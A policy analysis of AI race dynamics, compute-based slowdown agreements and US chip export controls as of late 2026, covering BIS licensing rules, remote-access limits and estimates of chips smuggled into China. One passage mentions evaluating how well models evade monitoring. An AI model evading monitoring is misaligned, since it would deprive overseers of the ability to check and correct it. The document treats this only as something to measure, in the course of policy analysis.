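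A national lead helps only if someone uses it. In late 2025 the ten best models, which came from several American companies, were within 0.2 points of one another on the scale of Ho and colleagues, or about four months of progress. A company two months ahead of a competitor in the same city would fall behind that competitor if it delayed by six months, however far behind China is. The American government could make all the companies slow down together, but a lead over China doesn't do this by itself.

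Graylin thinks that treating AI as a race creates the danger. He points out that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than the United States does, and so rejects the claim that American companies can't accept regulation because China won't slow down. He also notes that the loudest warnings about losing the race come from AI companies and their investors, who profit from light regulation. Clancy and Naugle describe how a race could escalate as each country responds to the other's growing AI power by building more, and may eventually try to damage the other's data centers or power supply.

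Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if he trusts the other to help, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is hunting alone. The comparison fits poorly because a country might well build superintelligence without help. It works better if the stag is a slowdown that both countries observe.

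Each country's incentive to keep the agreement then depends on how long a lead would last and what it would be worth. Both would have good reason to keep it if breaking it gained only a few months before the other caught up, but each would be tempted to break it first if those months could bring permanent dominance.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to limit training would be easier to negotiate while compute is concentrated. The United States and China together have about 82% of it, and a few companies do most of the frontier training. Compute is also easier to monitor than ideas, because inspectors can count chips and satellites can find large sites. Moving training to the Gulf, India and Europe would add more governments that have to agree and more sites to inspect.

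But a single training run no longer needs one of the largest sites. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million) ≈ 29,000 chips

Colossus 2 had the equivalent of more than a million chips in June 2026. With recent hardware, the training run would need about 30 MW, which many ordinary data centers could supply. If training methods keep becoming six times more efficient each year, training an equally good model two years later would take about 800 chips.

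*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some proposals assumed that developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. A reply points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models from 2026, and that its most capable ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

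Anthropic has responded by recommending a tenfold cut in the legal threshold, to 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With progress at sixfold a year, that cut would offset about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would have to fall again.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan warns that developers could get around such a limit with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on this measure but scored lower on Anthropic's index of ability, with 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of what models can do with checks on how well they evade monitoring and how much of the research AI does. Independent evaluators would need access to the developers to do this, so a government that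 only hosts the chips could contribute little.

Another approach is to limit a developer's total research compute, which is much harder to hide than a single training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies move chips from improving models to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, which they consider too short unless governments use the time to agree on something more durable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but enforcing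 a cap would require auditors who can see the chips as well as the figures.

The United States could impose such a cap on most frontier developers without anyone else's consent. But its advantage in compute probably gives it a lead of seven months, so it would risk losing that lead by delaying a year unless China slowed down too. China would have little reason to accept equal percentage limits, because they would leave it with a seventh of the American compute for as long as the agreement lasted.

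## What export controls do to the location of training

The United States can use export controls to limit the chips Chinese companies get, but it can't decide how much those companies train. The controls also affect American companies, because a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh may need an American license before it can receive chips. So far the controls have influenced where Chinese companies train their models more than where American companies do.

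### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licenses. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

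1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The main controls on data center chips start at a total processing performance of 4,800, so they cover nearly every chip used for frontier training. Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chips are going, where the buyer's parent company is headquartered and, increasingly, who will use the chips. BIS refuses nearly all applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", grants most that fall under a "presumption of approval" and decides the rest case by case.

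Many chips reach other countries without entering the United States. For example, TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, another company there builds it into a server, and the server goes straight to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule still makes such chips subject to American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* gives the foreign direct product rule's two tests, one for the type of product and one for its destination. An advanced chip meets the first test if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as all the leading factories do. The second test now covers destinations worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

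### From the China rules to the diffusion rule

The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes. They also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated almost as fast but had slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the Bureau of Industry and Security put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far developers could get by using more chips.

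The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It also required licenses for chips going to the Gulf and to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls therefore gave Chinese developers a reason to train abroad, even though they had plenty of electricity at home.

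The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's last major chip rule, would have limited where American companies could build as well. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and more than 120 countries in between had caps. The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was about 790 million TPP through 2027:

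790 million ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s

The draft agreement with the UAE in May 2025 was for 500,000 advanced chips a year. If each chip is counted as 2.5 H100s, one year's chips would have been about 25 times the basic cap.

Large cloud companies could get a separate authorization, subject to the limits on computing power abroad described earlier. They also couldn't put more than 7% of their total computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with 12 GW in total could have placed up to 840 MW in the UAE, enough for a large training site but far less than the planned 5 GW campus.

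The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier, according to the sanctions research company Kharon. The older controls stayed in force. Where exports to a country needed a license, BIS generally reviewed applications with a presumption of approval unless the buyer was Chinese or from another embargoed country, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

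Without the caps, the US government could decide the size of each foreign project separately. It approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and in July 2026 it let the Emirati government and certain companies buy chips without a license.

### Selling to China again

US policy on chip sales to China has also changed. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when BIS began requiring a license to export it. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

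In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further by agreeing to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. That includes the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100, but not the GB200, which has a TPP of roughly 40,000. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the exports must not reduce sales to American customers. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would provide more than half as much computing power as Huawei expects to produce in 2026.

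The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese developer therefore had some chance of approval if it applied for H200s for Inner Mongolia, but almost none if it applied for a data center it owned in Malaysia. This is an odd result if the aim is to limit Chinese training, because American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

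### What is in force in December 2026

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license for chips going to a foreign data center that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

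12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

With recent hardware, that much compute needs less than 1 MW. If the chips reach 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, a quarter of what Meituan used for its LongCat-2.0 model. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments without the data center needing a license, but far too few for a frontier model.

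Data centers that share work over a network count as one, Morrison Foerster explains, so renting 750 chips at each of 40 such sites wouldn't be a lawful way around the limit. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

The largest gap may be the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance, for example, needs very large numbers of chips for recommendations and also develops language models. The same chips can often do both, so an operator would have to check what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

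The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce considers the smuggling risk there higher than normal. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the reports are monthly and the first were due on December 1. Microsoft can therefore install chips in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company there needs one.

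Finally, the rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. This is roughly how the licensing now works:

| Where the chips go | License |
|---|---|
| China, for the H200 and weaker controlled chips | Required, decided case by case |
| China, for stronger chips | Required, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's own site abroad | Required, with a presumption of denial |
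| A foreign data center renting more than about 750 H100s' worth to Chinese companies | Required, decided case by case |
| The five added countries, for an American company | Not required, but the exporter must report |
| The five added countries, for anyone else | Required |
| The UAE | Not required for the government and certain companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Required |
| Canada, Japan and most of Europe | Not required |

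The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies in every foreign country in the table, so it should restore some of the protection that the UAE's exemption removed in July.

These rules don't require American companies to train in the United States. A company can build a training site in Canada or Finland without a chip license, and in Brazil if the exporter reports the shipments. President Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centers would restrict American companies far more than the export controls do.

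The government also promotes exports. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data center equipment, models and security. The packages must still comply with export controls, including any license requirements.

Two proposals in Congress would go further than the November rule. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. It would let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The November rule controls shipments and changes of use abroad, while the bill could also cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).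 A Senate bill was still pending in mid-November (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to verify their own location. The November rule relies mainly on companies investigating their customers.

### How many chips have reached China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two ways of counting smuggled chips.

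The first estimate starts with indictments and news reports about chips that left lawful supply chains. The reported cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for most of the total. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than it has in its data centers, a gap of about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Neither case is proven. Megaspeed reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, and scrutiny of the company was part of the background to the November rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

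Epoch AI then ran simulations to allow for false allegations and undetected smuggling. A simple version shows how the method works. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

If reports are 80% accurate and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is:

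191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own median from this method is 530,000. The result depends most on the detection rate, which is unknown. The simple version gives about 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 190,000 at 80%.

The second method multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells, which gives a median of 700,000. The two results are close, but each has a wide range. They also agree fairly well with older estimates, such as the median of 140,000 chips for 2024 from CNAS (2025). However, Epoch AI modeled its black-market calculation on the CNAS one, so their agreement does less to confirm the results than agreement between independent estimates would.

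By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. With another 660,000 smuggled in, smuggled chips would make up about 35% of the total. That share would be 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

Trade records offer a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian figures and found the $3.2 billion gap described earlier. Such a comparison can work because selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. At the Supermicro price of nearly $18,000 each, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

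But the records don't show which chips the servers contained. Two customs agencies' figures can differ for legitimate reasons, for example when goods from a third country pass through a Malaysian port. The 180,000 can't simply be added to the 660,000, because the larger figure already includes diversions through Malaysia.

SemiAnalysis has a newer and higher figure. Its data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

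Smuggling continues partly because the lawful alternatives have been poor. China's $18 billion of H20s provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at $82,000 each. Smuggled chips may cost up to twice the manufacturer's price, but even then they cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. The H20's fast memory makes it better for inference than this comparison suggests, but it is an expensive way to train a model.

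Enforcement depends heavily on sellers checking their buyers, and Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling cases that show the limits of such checks. Some purchases are also small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but it may be enough for a weapons laboratory to run one.

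### Whether Chinese training will move home

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before the November rule. It told its cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If the 51% rule applied to capacity, a site as large as DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia could still have rented about 286,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies, far more than the government's threshold of 750.

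The new rule already seems to be affecting business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. At the Carnegie model's revenue of $2.4 billion a year per 100 MW, that would pay for about 520 MW for one year, or 175 MW for three. Morales reports that Nvidia has warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

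SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference abroad. This makes sense because a company can serve users from many small, separate sites, each below the threshold, while a large training run needs its chips to work together. But training in China requires chips there, and Downing finds that the country is running short of both rented Nvidia chips and the weaker ones it can buy legally. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s has risen to $2.8 million.

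The US government can't remove the chips already in Malaysia, but an operator that ignores the February deadline risks "future export restrictions", which would seriously hurt a company that has to replace its hardware every few years. BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tougher licensing. The first test will be whether the big sites in Johor lose their Chinese customers after February or BIS grants enough licenses for them to stay.

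### Self-reliance and lost partners

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. In September 2023, less than a year after the first rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometers. Chinese AI companies that once preferred Nvidia now have a strong reason to help Huawei improve its chips and software.

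Supporters reply that Huawei will still produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Beijing also restricted H20 imports in 2025 just after Washington allowed them again, which suggests that selling China more chips wouldn't end its drive for self-reliance. A critic could answer that Beijing restricted them because it had learned that Washington might cut off the supply at any time.

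Both sides can be right, because the controls leave China with fewer chips now but may give it a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. How much that matters depends on whether the next few years of AI development are decisive.

The other criticism is that restrictions drive partners toward Chinese suppliers. Critics also said this of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Such a switch is unlikely for large training sites as long as Huawei is short of chips. The risk is more serious for smaller buyers in the five added countries, because they now face a licensing process that their American competitors can skip. A Malaysian company that needs a few hundred chips for inference could reasonably choose Huawei's if it can get them.

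### License delays and grid delays

For a company choosing between an American and a foreign site, a late export license has much the same effect as a late grid connection, because both leave an expensive project without income. The Carnegie model can therefore show how long a license would have to take to keep a data center in the United States.

In peacetime, an Emirati site is worth about $350 million more per 100 MW than an American one. A six-month delay costs about the same amount, so a license that held up the Emirati site for six months would cancel its advantage. But if the American site is also late, the license has to take much longer:

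| Delay at the American site | License delay that would cancel the UAE's advantage |
|---|---|
| None | About 6 months |
| 1 year | About 18 months |
| 18 months | About 2 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that a delay costs an Emirati site as much as an American one and that waiting for a license delays the whole project. They also leave out the risk of war. In practice, the developer can build while it waits. G42 got its first approval six months after the campus announcement, but the first 200 MW of buildings weren't finished until more than a year later, so waiting for that approval probably didn't delay the project much. The government can have more effect by leaving the outcome uncertain, because lenders don't want to pay for a building that may never get its chips.

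Strict licensing can therefore keep American training at home only while American sites can get power. If they can't, refusing licenses for foreign sites would leave chips idle or unsold. At the revenue assumed in the Carnegie model, each idle gigawatt would cost about $24 billion a year in revenue. The companies would press for exemptions, and they have already won one in the November rule. Faster grid connections and more on-site power would make it much easier for the government to be selective about which foreign sites it licenses.

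Cheap power in China can't make up for the extra cost of smuggled chips. Suppose a 100 MW site would normally cost $3 billion, 80% of it for chips, servers and networking. If smuggling adds 50% to the price of that hardware, the owner pays an extra $1.2 billion. Twelve years of free electricity, valued at American prices, would be worth about $550 million today, less than half of the extra cost. The owner would also have to pay the markup again whenever it replaced the chips.

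The November rule could even make it easier for American companies to train abroad. If Chinese customers leave Malaysia, they will vacate data centers that already have power. Nusajaya alone had 473 MW in October. An American company facing a three-year wait for a grid connection in Virginia could rent that space and, under the exemption, install its own chips there without a license.
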